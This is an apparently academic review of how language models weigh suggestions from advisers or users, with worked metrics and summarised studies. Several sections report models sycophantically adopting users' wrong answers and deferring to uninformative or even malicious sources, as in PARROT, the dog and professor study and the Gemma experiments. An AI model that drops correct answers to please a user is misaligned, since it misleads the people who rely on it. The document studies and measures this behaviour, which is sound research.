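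The switch rate fixes this problem, but it doesn't show why GPT-5 switched on only 12 questions. GPT-5 may have checked each claim and found it wrong, or it may give almost no weight to what a user says about the answer. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would have to suggest the correct option on some of the 101 questions that GPT-5 got wrong. Its low switch rate in PARROT would be good evidence of judgement if it adopted most of those suggestions, but would look more like indifference if it adopted almost none.

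A model tested only on incorrect suggestions can look almost perfect even if it also rejects most correct ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Together, the models rejected 99% to 100% of the wrong recommendations. But the model most prone to rejecting recommendations also rejected 58% to 96% of the correct ones, and it did so more often when they came with a more detailed account of how someone had checked them.

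### A design with correct and wrong hints

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, 100 difficult questions to answer by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The models were tested with no hint, with a wrong hint and with a correct hint. In the standard wording, the hint appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier guess, with a remark that the model was unsure.

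| Measure | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer: no hint, then correct hint | 29%, 46% | 13%, 34% |
| Gave the wrong hinted answer: no hint, then wrong hint | 2%, 10% | 3%, 21% |
| Raw follow gap: before hints, then with hints | 27 points, 36 points | 10 points, 13 points |
| Movement to correct hints, as a share of the room to switch | 24% | 24% |
| Movement to wrong hints, as a share of the room to switch | 8% | 19% |

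The last three rows are calculated from the published rates. Most of the raw follow gap existed before any hint was given, as in the running example. The last two rows approximate switch rates by dividing each increase by the share of questions on which the model had not already given the hinted answer. By this estimate, the two models accepted correct hints about equally often, but Nemotron accepted wrong hints more than twice as often as the other model. A test needs both correct and wrong hints to show this pattern.

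These numbers are rough. Qwen3.5's accuracy without hints was 29% in the first run and 25% in a repeat. Over three repetitions with wrong hints in the assistant's voice, Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer 11.7% of the time and Nemotron 17.7%, a smaller gap than the 10% and 21% in the table. Nemotron's accuracy also rose from 13% to 19% with a wrong hint. This may be noise, or any hint may change how the model searches. If any hint does, some of Nemotron's improvement with correct hints also came from having a hint and not from what the hint said.

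In another part of the study, Pagadala and colleagues varied the evidence instead of the correctness of the hint. They gave four models passages to read and a confidently stated wrong answer. When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the correct answer, the models gave the hinted answer in 38% to 89% of responses. When the passages contained the correct answer, Nemotron gave the hinted answer in 27.5% of responses and the other three models in only 0.6% to 3.0%. These three models therefore repeated the hint mainly when they had nothing to check it against. Some of the repetition would have happened anyway, since each hint was an answer that the same model had previously given without any passages.

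Neither PARROT nor the search-agent study used labels from a real second model. PARROT's wrong options were random, and most of the wrong hints in the search-agent study were the model's own earlier errors, which models tend to accept especially often. Models would probably accept a real classifier's errors more often than random options but less often than their own earlier errors. Both studies show how to measure acceptance and rejection, but their rates don't predict the rates for a particular classifier.

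### What the switch gap detects

When two models disagree on a two-class task, the suggestion is correct exactly when the receiver's own answer is wrong. A positive switch gap therefore means the receiver changes its answer more often when that answer is wrong than when it is right. This could happen because the receiver switches more often when its confidence is low, without using any information about the adviser.

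A receiver can be good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones and still lose accuracy by switching to an adviser's labels. If a coin flip chose the adviser's labels in the running example, they would dispute about 350 of the receiver's 700 right answers and 150 of its 300 wrong ones. If the receiver switched at the same rates as before, it would lose 140 right answers and fix about 113 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall from 70% to about 67%, although its switch gap would still be 35 points and its d′ still 0.93.

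Some evidence suggests that models can detect their own errors. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models give in to a biased prompt more often when their original answer was wrong. The PARROT counts show the same pattern, and the correctness of the suggestion can't explain it because every PARROT suggestion is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the suggested answer on 6% of the questions it had answered correctly and on 23% of those where it had chosen a wrong option other than the suggested one. For DeepSeek-Chat, the figures were 37% and 63%. All 22 models switched more often when their own answer was wrong, though the difference was only half a percentage point for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which accepted almost every suggestion.

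With three or more classes, both models can be wrong and still disagree. These cases help the analyst distinguish between the receiver detecting its own errors and recognising a good suggestion. Suppose a three-class version of the running example has another 100 such messages, and the receiver switches on 70 of them.

| Items where the models disagree | Receiver's own answer | Suggestion | Switch rate |
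|---|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser right | wrong | right | 75% |
| Both wrong, with different labels | wrong | wrong | 70% |
| Only the receiver right | right | wrong | 40% |

The last two rows differ by 30 points. The suggestion is wrong in both, so this difference comes from the receiver following suggestions more often when its own answer is wrong. The first two rows differ by only 5 points. The receiver's own answer is wrong in both, so this difference is a better measure of whether it can distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones. These differences add up to the original 35-point gap, most of which therefore depends on whether the receiver's own answer was wrong.

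Over all disagreements, the receiver now switches on 110 of 200 incorrect suggestions, or 55%, so the switch gap would fall to 20 points. The two reliance ratios would still give a gap of 35 points if every changed answer went to the suggested label, because they leave out cases where both models are wrong. *Knowing About Knowing*, which used four-option questions, therefore also reports accuracy over all initial disagreements, which keeps these cases in the denominator. A report should state which version of the gap it uses and preferably give all three switch rates.

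Comparing the rows can mislead because messages that both models get wrong are probably harder than messages that only the receiver gets wrong, so the receiver may be less confident in its answers to them and switch more readily. Running each message with both a correct and an incorrect suggestion, as described earlier, removes this difference in difficulty. The analyst can then compare how often the receiver accepts each kind of suggestion on the messages it got wrong unaided, using only incorrect suggestions that differ from its original answer.

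## Comparing the pair with each model alone and with a perfect chooser

A receiver can follow correct suggestions much more often than incorrect ones and still do no better than the adviser alone. To find out whether the pair is worth running, an analyst has to compare it with other ways of using the same two sets of labels.

| How the final labels are chosen | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 700 | 70% |
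| Receiver switches at random on 63.3% of disagreements | 763 | 76.3% |
| Adviser alone | 800 | 80% |
| Actual pair | 810 | 81% |
| Perfect chooser, right whenever either model is right | 900 | 90% |

The comparison with the better of the two models matters most, because a pair can easily beat the weaker one. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI. Ma and Zhang's largest gain also disappeared when they compared the combination with the stronger helper alone.

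*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* also tested a prompt that, unlike those described earlier, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the random forest's real label and predicted probability for each borrower. On 2,000 borrowers, the language model alone was 78.6% accurate with the same eight features, and the forest alone was 82.1% accurate. The published recall and F1 score (which combines recall with precision) imply that the combination was about 80.3% accurate, better than the language model alone but worse than the forest.

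The researchers recommend the combination because it caught more defaulters, about 217 of the 442 compared with the forest's 165. It also raised about 169 false alarms, compared with 82. A lender might accept the extra false alarms, but when the researchers retrained the forest with defaulters oversampled, it caught 56% of them by itself, compared with 49% for the combination, and its F1 score was slightly higher (0.537 against 0.524). This comparison is approximate because the retrained forest's figures come from a larger test set. Still, the adviser alone should be tuned for the same goal as the pair before anyone credits the receiver with the improvement.

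### How much of the gain needs no judgement

The random switcher in the table accepts as many disputed suggestions as the real receiver, but picks them at random. On average, it makes 127 rescues and 63 regressions, a gain of 6.3 points over the receiver's unaided answers. The real receiver gains 11 points, so the other 4.7 come from accepting correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones.

The random part has a simple formula:

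gain from random switching = switch rate × (adviser's accuracy − receiver's unaided accuracy) = 0.633 × 10 points = 6.3 points

Random switching therefore gives an accuracy between those of the two models, so a receiver that only switches or keeps its own answer needs some discrimination to beat both. If the adviser is less accurate than the receiver, the random part is negative. With the coin-flip adviser described earlier, it would be −10.1 points, and discrimination would add back only 7.4.

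This baseline is harder to beat than the 73.4% in the previous section because the random switcher never rejects a label that both models agreed on.

A new prompt can raise accuracy just by raising the switch rate. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point about explanations that lead people to follow more advice. Some language models switch almost at random. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes several models that first declined to answer and then adopted a user's correct and incorrect suggestions at similar rates, around 45% to 50%.

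With 190 switches, accuracy in the running example could be anywhere from 69% to 89%. Random switching gives 76.3%, which is below the 79% midpoint of that range. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) predicted in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people's accuracy would be close to the midpoint. That may be a reasonable guess about people, but when the adviser is usually right, it assumes they have some ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

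### Loss from the switch rate and loss from discrimination

The random switcher shows what a receiver has gained. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from the other end and ask why a decision-maker falls short of the best possible result. They compare it with a rational decision-maker who sees the item and both labels, works out how likely each label is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The framework uses four scores:

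- The *baseline* is the score from always using the same model, whichever is better.
- The *benchmark* is the rational decision-maker's expected score.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the rational decision-maker's expected score if it must switch as often as the real one did. It accepts the suggestions with the largest expected advantage first.
- The *behavioural performance* is the real decision-maker's score.

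The two losses are then

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − behavioural performance) / (benchmark − baseline)

A simplified version for the running example uses the perfect chooser as the benchmark. It would switch on the 200 messages where only the adviser is right and score 90%. If it had to make exactly 190 switches, it would miss 10 of those messages and score 89%. The real receiver scored 81%, so it lost 1 point through its switch rate and 8 through poor discrimination. The perfect chooser scores 10 points above the 80% baseline, so the two losses are 0.1 and 0.8 of the available gain.

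The same calculation separates the three receivers that all reached 81%.

| Receiver | Switches | Gain from random switching | Gain from discrimination | Loss from switch rate | Loss from discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 110 | 3.7 points | 7.3 points | 9 points | 0 |
| Running example | 190 | 6.3 points | 4.7 points | 1 point | 8 points |
| Compliant | 290 | 9.7 points | 1.3 points | 9 points | 0 |

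The cautious receiver needs to switch more often and the compliant one less often, while the receiver in the running example needs to choose better which suggestions to follow. A discrimination loss of zero doesn't always show that a receiver can tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The compliant receiver rejected only ten suggestions, and a receiver that rejected none would also have a discrimination loss of zero, because following every suggestion leaves no choice about which ones to follow.

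#### The benchmark depends on what the receiver can know

The perfect chooser in this simplified version knows the reference label, whereas the rational decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' paper knows only the available signals and how often each label is right given those signals.

Suppose the adviser's confidence is the only useful signal, and it splits the 300 disagreements as follows.

| Adviser's confidence | Disagreements | Adviser right | Receiver right |
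|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 150 | 30 |
| Low | 120 | 50 | 70 |

The best rule is to switch when confidence is high and keep the receiver's answer when it is low. This gives 600 + 150 + 70 = 820 correct answers, or 82%. With exactly 190 switches, the best expected accuracy is 81.8%. The receiver's 81% is 1 point below the best rule's 82% and 9 points below the perfect chooser.

The choice of benchmark also affects how we judge the receiver's switch rate. The receiver switches on 63.3% of disagreements, which looks like under-reliance compared with the perfect chooser's 66.7% but over-reliance compared with the confidence rule's 60%. A real receiver also reads the message, which may give it more information than the confidence score does, so its proper benchmark lies between 82% and 90%.

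The benchmark is hard to estimate for text because almost every message is unique. Guo and colleagues propose two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities. If each message appears only once, this amounts to knowing the answer, so the upper bound equals the perfect chooser's performance. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better choice for each group and use held-out data to avoid making the groups too small.

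Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three experiments with people. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice, and suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the benchmark did, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even the rational decision-maker gained little from having both labels. People therefore had almost no chance to improve on the AI.

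The main analysis used the upper bound, which probably overstates discrimination loss, as the perfect chooser does in the running example. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with grouped signals and reached the same conclusions, which makes the result for the law-school questions more convincing.

### Why the perfect chooser is a ceiling and not a target

On a two-class task, choosing the right model for a message they disagree on is the same problem as classifying the message correctly. The perfect chooser always makes this choice correctly because it has the reference labels. Its score is 100% minus the share of messages that both models get wrong.

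This score can be high even if one model contributes no information. If coin flips replaced the receiver's unaided answers, they would be right on about 100 of the adviser's 200 errors, so the perfect chooser would again score 90%. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) has a similar example, in which five simple classifiers all had accuracies close to 50%, but a perfect chooser among them scored 99.5%. A perfect chooser among five independent coin flips would score 96.9%.

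The perfect chooser's score also depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If all 200 of the adviser's errors fell on messages that the receiver also got wrong, the perfect chooser would score 80%, the same as the adviser alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves a related result, that no rule for combining two answers and their confidence signals can beat the better decision-maker when the correlation between the errors is above a certain level.

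Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish three gains over the best single model: the gain of a perfect chooser, the largest gain possible with a stated signal, and the gain that a real method achieves. In the running example with the confidence signal, these are 10 points, 2 points and 1 point.

They measured the first and third with eight small models on four benchmarks. The perfect chooser beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. The routers used only the question, whereas a receiver also gets the adviser's answer, but methods that used all eight models' answers or confidence scores did little better. The best of these five methods on each benchmark gained 2.0 points on two benchmarks and 0.6 on a third, and lost 2.5 points on arithmetic. Each benchmark had only 200 to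 300 questions, so the small gains are uncertain, but the methods clearly missed most of the perfect chooser's advantage.

Luck can further raise the perfect chooser's score when models sample their answers. If two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, committing to either gives 50%, but a chooser that sees which answer turned out right gets 75%. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, estimated this effect for eleven models on three benchmarks, assuming that they sample independently. Luck added between 0.4 and 5.1 points to the score from committing in advance to the best model for each question. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, suggest sampling each option twice and counting it as right only if both answers are right. This removes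 much of the luck, but it also penalises good options that sometimes fail.

But luck doesn't explain most of the gap between real methods and a perfect chooser. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the best of many router configurations still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect chooser on five benchmarks. On one of them, judging each model by the majority of ten samples lowered the perfect chooser's score only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The routers mostly learned which models were better overall rather than which would be right on a particular question.

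A fairer target has the same information as the receiver. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) uses a reference policy that receives the same observations as the language model and has no access to the simulation's hidden state. This policy still has one advantage, because it uses the true probabilities behind the simulation. For a company's classifier, a practical equivalent would be a simple rule based on the two labels and the confidence score, fitted on separate messages. The company could use this rule, unlike the perfect chooser.

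### A graph network's label as the suggestion

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, compared a receiver with both its adviser and a perfect chooser. The task was to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects. The adviser was a graph neural network, which classifies a paper using the papers connected to it by citations. The researchers trained the network beforehand and kept it fixed during the test. The receivers were Qwen2.5 agents that could call the network as a tool.

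They sorted the papers by the share of each paper's linked papers that were on the same subject, because labels are easier to infer when linked papers are alike. The results for the largest agent, which has 7 billion parameters, are averages over five runs with 50 papers per row. In a separate run, the agent could look up the known subjects of linked papers but had no access to the network.

| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent, no tools | Network alone | Agent with network | Agent with neighbours' subjects | Perfect chooser | Agreement with network |
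|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 41% | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 62% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 81% | 93% | 99.2% |

The agent's answers with the network matched its answers without tools only 17% to 37% of the time, so little of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The agent must have switched to the network's label on at least about 96% of the papers where its unaided answer differed. In 83% of cases it made a single tool call, reading the label but not a separate score that the prompt described as indicating when the network was likely to be wrong.

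Following the network still raised the agent's average accuracy from 26% to 48%. But the network alone also scored 48%, so the agent's judgment about which suggestions to follow added nothing to accuracy.

Agreement rose with model size, from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. A model with 0.5 billion parameters could hardly use the tool. Almost all of the rise occurred between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so these results are only weak evidence for a general trend.

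#### What the gap to the perfect chooser includes

At 7 billion parameters, the perfect chooser beat the agent with the network by 12, 18 and 22 points in the three rows. Wang and Vemuri call this gap the "cost of deference", but the agent didn't have all the chooser's options. The chooser picks among three separate runs, in which the agent had the network, the neighbours' subjects or no tools. An agent that had only the network couldn't look up the neighbours' subjects. In the last row, looking them up for every paper instead of using the network would have gained 10 of the 22 points.

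The gap can also grow when deference hardly changes. In the last row, it rose from 12 points for the 3-billion model to 22 for the 7-billion model, although both followed the network almost all the time. The alternatives had improved, but the accuracy of the agent with the network still depended on the frozen network. A chooser limited to the network's label and the agent's own unaided answer would match the running example more closely, and its ceiling would be the same or lower.

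#### A gate and the limits of its information

Wang and Vemuri then tried a *gate*, a fixed rule that chose the agent with neighbours' subjects when enough of the labelled neighbours shared a subject, and the agent with the network otherwise. The gate raised accuracy from 71% to 83% where linked papers were mostly on the same subject, but lowered it from 29% to 18% where they mostly weren't, and from 44% to 41% in between. Overall, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

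To estimate how well any gate could do, they used four features: how uniform the neighbours' subjects were, how much the neighbours disagreed, how many links the paper had, and how confident the network was. For each paper, one method found the 31 most similar papers in the other runs and chose the option that had worked best for them. It scored 53.7%, and a coarser method scored 50.8%. The perfect chooser scored 65.6%, which was 17.5 points above the agent with the network, and these methods recovered between a sixth and a third of that gap.

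Wang and Vemuri treat a third as roughly the most that these features allow, though they say they haven't proved it. The estimate is better evidence of a minimum because, as Shihab and colleagues point out, a trained method shows what that kind of method can achieve, and a better one might get more from the same signals. The methods here had only 750 papers in all, and the four features left out the papers' text and the network's warning score.

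The prompt told the agent to consult its tools before answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have called the network without being told to. The prompt may also have encouraged the agent to accept the result. In a smaller test with three sets of 60 papers, Qwen again agreed with the network 98% of the time, but Mistral-7B agreed only 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%. The near-total deference may therefore be partly specific to Qwen. The other two models didn't benefit from disagreeing more often, scoring 32% and 36% while the network alone scored 49%.

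## Whether following tracks the adviser's reliability

The 7-billion-parameter agent in Wang and Vemuri's experiment followed its adviser almost every time, both on papers where the adviser was usually wrong and on papers where it was usually right. Following was sensible in both groups because the agent's unaided answers were less accurate than the adviser's. The result therefore can't show whether the agent would follow less if the adviser were less accurate than the agent. Testing this requires varying the adviser's reliability while keeping everything else the same.

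A receiver that doesn't adjust can lose accuracy. Suppose the receiver in the running example always switches at its usual rates (75% of disputed suggestions that are right and 40% of those that are wrong), and the adviser's errors fall at random. With a correct suggestion, it ends up right on 92.5% of messages: the 70% it had right unaided plus three quarters of the rest. With a wrong one, it ends up right on 42%, because it keeps only 60% of the 70%. Kawada and Kellis derive the adviser accuracy at which such a receiver breaks even:

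break-even accuracy = (unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong suggestions) / (accuracy with correct suggestions − accuracy with wrong suggestions) = (0.70 − 0.42) / (0.925 − 0.42) = 55.4%

The break-even point is higher on easy messages. If the receiver were right on 90% of a group of messages unaided and switched at the same rates, the adviser would have to be right on more than 82.8% of them to help. An adviser with 80% accuracy would make the receiver less accurate on that group. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a system that applies this comparison. It estimates each adviser's reliability from past questions and consults advisers only when it expects the result to be more accurate than the model's own answer.

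### Why probabilities tell more than labels

As the earlier example of greedy answers showed, a suggestion can have a large influence without changing the label. The change in a label's *log-odds* measures that influence. For a label with probability *p*,

log-odds = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

In natural log-odds, the rise from 0.05 to 0.40 in that example, which left the label unchanged, is a shift of 2.54, while the rise from 0.48 to 0.52, which flipped the label, is a shift of 0.16. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Log-odds are a better scale here than percentage points because evidence of a given strength should multiply the odds by the same number, whatever the starting odds.

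### How far a suggestion should move the receiver

Suppose a task has *K* options and the adviser is right with probability *r*. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other *K* − 1 options. If the suggested option is correct, the adviser had probability *r* of suggesting it. If some other option is correct, that probability was only (1 − *r*)/(*K* − 1). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested option by the ratio of these two probabilities, so

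log-odds shift = log[*r*(*K* − 1) / (1 − *r*)]

With four options and an adviser accuracy of 0.7, the ratio is 0.7 × 3 / 0.3 = 7, and the shift is log 7, or 1.95. A receiver that gave the suggested option a probability of 10% should raise it to 44%, and one that gave it 25% should raise it to 70%. The shift is zero if the adviser's accuracy is at chance (*r* = 1/*K*) and negative if it is below chance, in which case the receiver should lower the option's probability.

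With two classes and an adviser of accuracy *r*, the ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*). A receiver with confidence *c* in its own answer starts with odds of (1 − *c*)/*c* for the other label. The product of the two exceeds 1 only if *r* is greater than *c*, so the receiver should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the receiver's confidence. If an adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees, a receiver that is 70% confident should switch, because the suggested label now has a probability of 63%, but one that is 90% confident should keep its answer, because the suggested label has a probability of only 31%.

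The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, but they usually aren't. Kawada and Kellis give the general version, in which a suggestion is weaker evidence if the adviser often makes it by mistake. Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time on a task with the classes "complaint", "question" and "other". When the correct label is "complaint", 90% of its errors are "other" and 10% are "question". A suggestion of "question" then multiplies the odds of "question" against "complaint" by 0.7/0.03, or about 23. A suggestion of "other" multiplies the odds of "other" against "complaint" by only 0.7/0.27, or about 2.6.

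Even with two classes, an adviser can be more accurate on one than on the other. If a third of messages are complaints, an adviser that recognises half of them and 95% of the others has an overall accuracy of 80%. Its suggestion of "complaint" should multiply the receiver's odds on that label by 0.50/0.05 = 10, and its suggestion of "other" should multiply the odds on that label by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Using the overall accuracy would give 0.80/0.20 = 4 in both cases. A prompt that states the adviser's accuracy for each label therefore gives the receiver more information than one that states only the overall accuracy.

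The benchmark also assumes that the two models make errors independently. In the running example they share 100 errors, while independence would give 60. The extra shared errors make little difference to how often the adviser is right when the models disagree, which is 66.7% of the time, compared with 63.2% under independence.

### An invented adviser with a stated accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues compared several models with this benchmark. They asked each model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then gave the invented adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and explained that 50% was chance. The adviser's answer matched the receiver's first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out (neutral advice). The receiver's first answer was either visible or hidden. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each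 of the 36 resulting conditions.

The researchers took the receiver's confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they rescaled them until confidence roughly matched accuracy on 40,000 other questions.

Opposite advice changed 85.0% of Gemma's answers when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The averages imply that neutral advice changed about 12% when the first answer was hidden, so most of the 85.0% was due to the opposite advice. Gemma switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, so it used that information. But with the first answer hidden, opposite advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the benchmark allows, compared with 1.10 times for advice that agreed with its first answer.

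The figure of 2.58 is an average of ratios from individual trials. These ratios become unstable when the correct change is small, and they are undefined at a stated accuracy of 50%, where the correct change is zero. The confidence at which Gemma stopped switching is easier to interpret. The researchers measured it with hidden answers and 10,000 questions per condition. They measured it only at accuracies up to 70%, because Gemma switched almost every time at higher ones.

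| Stated accuracy | Confidence above which the receiver should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma kept it more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The benchmark threshold equals the adviser's accuracy, so the last column also shows how accurate the adviser would have to be to justify Gemma's behaviour. Gemma treated an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose answers carry no information, as if it were right 77% of the time.

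Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 0.21 higher on average when it could see that answer, although seeing it added no new information. This increase partly offset the overreaction to opposite advice. Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was 0.30 below the benchmark when the answer was hidden, but only 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. The gap was smaller with the answer visible because two errors acted in opposite directions, so it isn't evidence of good judgement.

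On a task where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, its answer was sometimes replaced with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of the right ones, so it wasn't simply copying the visible answer.

Larger models did no better. The corresponding ratio for opposite advice was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. Seeing its first answer made little difference to GPT-4o, which switched in 83.8% of trials with the answer visible and 87.9% without. The researchers couldn't get probabilities for o1-preview, but it switched in 36.2% of trials with its first answer visible and 81.8% without. All of these figures come from the 2025 preprint, and the later version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 may report different numbers.

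### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the log-odds shift for three small models that reason before answering: Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. Each model answered 800 four-option exam questions with and without a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". Other versions credited the answer to a professor or a friend. The researchers chose the suggested options without regard to correctness, so that the models' probabilities for those options without a suggestion covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They estimated each probability from 500 sampled answers per question and condition for Qwen and Gemma, and 200 for SmolLM3.

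The average shift was roughly constant for unaided probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. It was 2.40 for the dog and 3.86 for the professor in Qwen, and 2.08 and 3.42 in Gemma. The friend had about the same effect as the dog. The researchers describe the change as an *exponential tilt*:

new probability of the suggested option ∝ old probability × exp(Δ)

The probabilities of the other options shrink by about the same proportion. The shift Δ is the sum of a term for the source and a term for the question and option. The second term matters because suggestions shifted answers much more on some questions than on others, whatever the source. Across questions, the shifts for the dog and the friend correlated at 0.78 to 0.89.

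The same shift can change the follow rate by very different amounts. Qwen's average shift for the dog raises an option's probability from 10% to 55%, from 25% to 79%, or from 50% to 92%. Induced following can therefore differ between two sets of items even if the receiver gives the suggestions the same weight in both.

The benchmark formula also gives the adviser accuracy that would justify each shift. Qwen's response to the dog would be justified if the dog were right 79% of the time, and its response to the professor if the professor were right 94% of the time. For Gemma, the figures are 73% and 91%.

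The shift may not be constant for every receiver. Kawada and Kellis fitted a formula that also multiplies the log-odds between the suggested answer and any other by a weight, which is 1 for a Bayesian receiver. For nine models on arithmetic problems, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, a receiver that had considered its own answer nine times as probable as the suggested one would start from a ratio of only 2.4, before the suggestion added its effect. In the dog experiment, the closest equivalent was between 0.92 and 1.09. The tasks differ, and Kawada and Kellis measured probabilities directly at the answer, while the other team sampled answers after the model had reasoned. An experimenter can check whether the shift is constant by plotting it against the unaided probability, which gives a flat line if the weight is 1.

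### Stated accuracies from 0% to 100%

Guo and colleagues then told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor was right with a stated probability and otherwise equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, which matches the benchmark's assumptions exactly. They used 200 questions for each model, with 200 sampled answers for each stated accuracy. The suggested option for each question stayed the same, so only the stated accuracy could explain a difference.

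| Stated accuracy | Benchmark shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Both models moved towards the suggestion even when the prompt described a predictor that was always wrong. The shift should rise by 5.89 as the predictor's stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, but it rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

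The table also shows why testing one level of reliability is not enough. An experimenter who tested only a predictor with 95% accuracy would conclude that Qwen weighs advice almost perfectly. Gemma gives too much weight to a predictor with 50% accuracy and too little to one with 75%, so testing only a predictor with some accuracy between those two would make Gemma look well calibrated too.

With 200 samples, the estimated log-odds can't go above about 6, which might hide some of the response at high accuracies. This limit can't explain the positive shifts at and below chance. Gemma was also far from the limit, choosing the suggested option in 71% of answers at a stated accuracy of 5% and in only 75% at 95%.

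The models could move away from an option when the prompt rejected it directly. When a professor thought that the answer was "not (X)", the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the shift to about 0.44 in both models, much smaller than for the dog but still positive. When the suggestion came in a retrieved passage, a warning not to rely on it cut Qwen's shift for the professor from 3.67 to 1.71.

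One possible cause is training that rewards a model for following suggestions. The researchers trained a tiny model on an artificial task, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it moved strongly towards the uninformative source as well. This shows that such training can have this effect, but not that it caused the behaviour of Qwen or Gemma.

Two numbers summarise how a receiver responds to stated accuracy: its shift at chance, which should be 0, and the increase in its shift per unit increase in the benchmark, which should be 1. The row for Gemma 3 12B is only roughly comparable with the other two because its values come from switching thresholds converted to log-odds.

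| Receiver | Accuracies compared | Shift at chance | Increase per unit of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, first answer hidden | 50% to 70% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | 5% to 95% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4-E2B | 5% to 95% | 1.6 | 0.07 |

All three models gave weight to worthless suggestions. But Gemma 3 12B reacted too strongly to differences in the adviser's stated accuracy, while the two smaller models hardly reacted. Size may explain the difference, since the smaller models have only about 2 billion parameters each. The number of options, the description of the adviser, or the reasoning before each answer may also explain it. It isn't safe to assume that a current frontier model would show either pattern.

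### Whether a receiver may doubt the stated accuracy

A receiver may doubt the accuracy stated in the prompt. Someone who mentions a prediction probably thinks it is worth mentioning, and few people would quote a predictor that is always wrong. If the receiver is unsure, the benchmark should use the accuracy it expects, which may lie between the stated figure and its own guess. Such doubt would produce the pattern in the table, a positive shift at chance and a weak response to the stated accuracy.

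Doubt about the stated accuracy would have to be extreme, though. Gemma's shifts at stated accuracies of 5% and 95% fit a model that gives the stated figure a weight of 10% and otherwise expects the predictor to be right 66% of the time. For Qwen, the weight is 16% and the expected accuracy is 95%. It is hard to see why a model should expect 95% accuracy from a predictor it knows nothing about. Qwen's responses were also erratic, with a larger shift at a stated accuracy of 1% (2.83) than at 5% (2.53).

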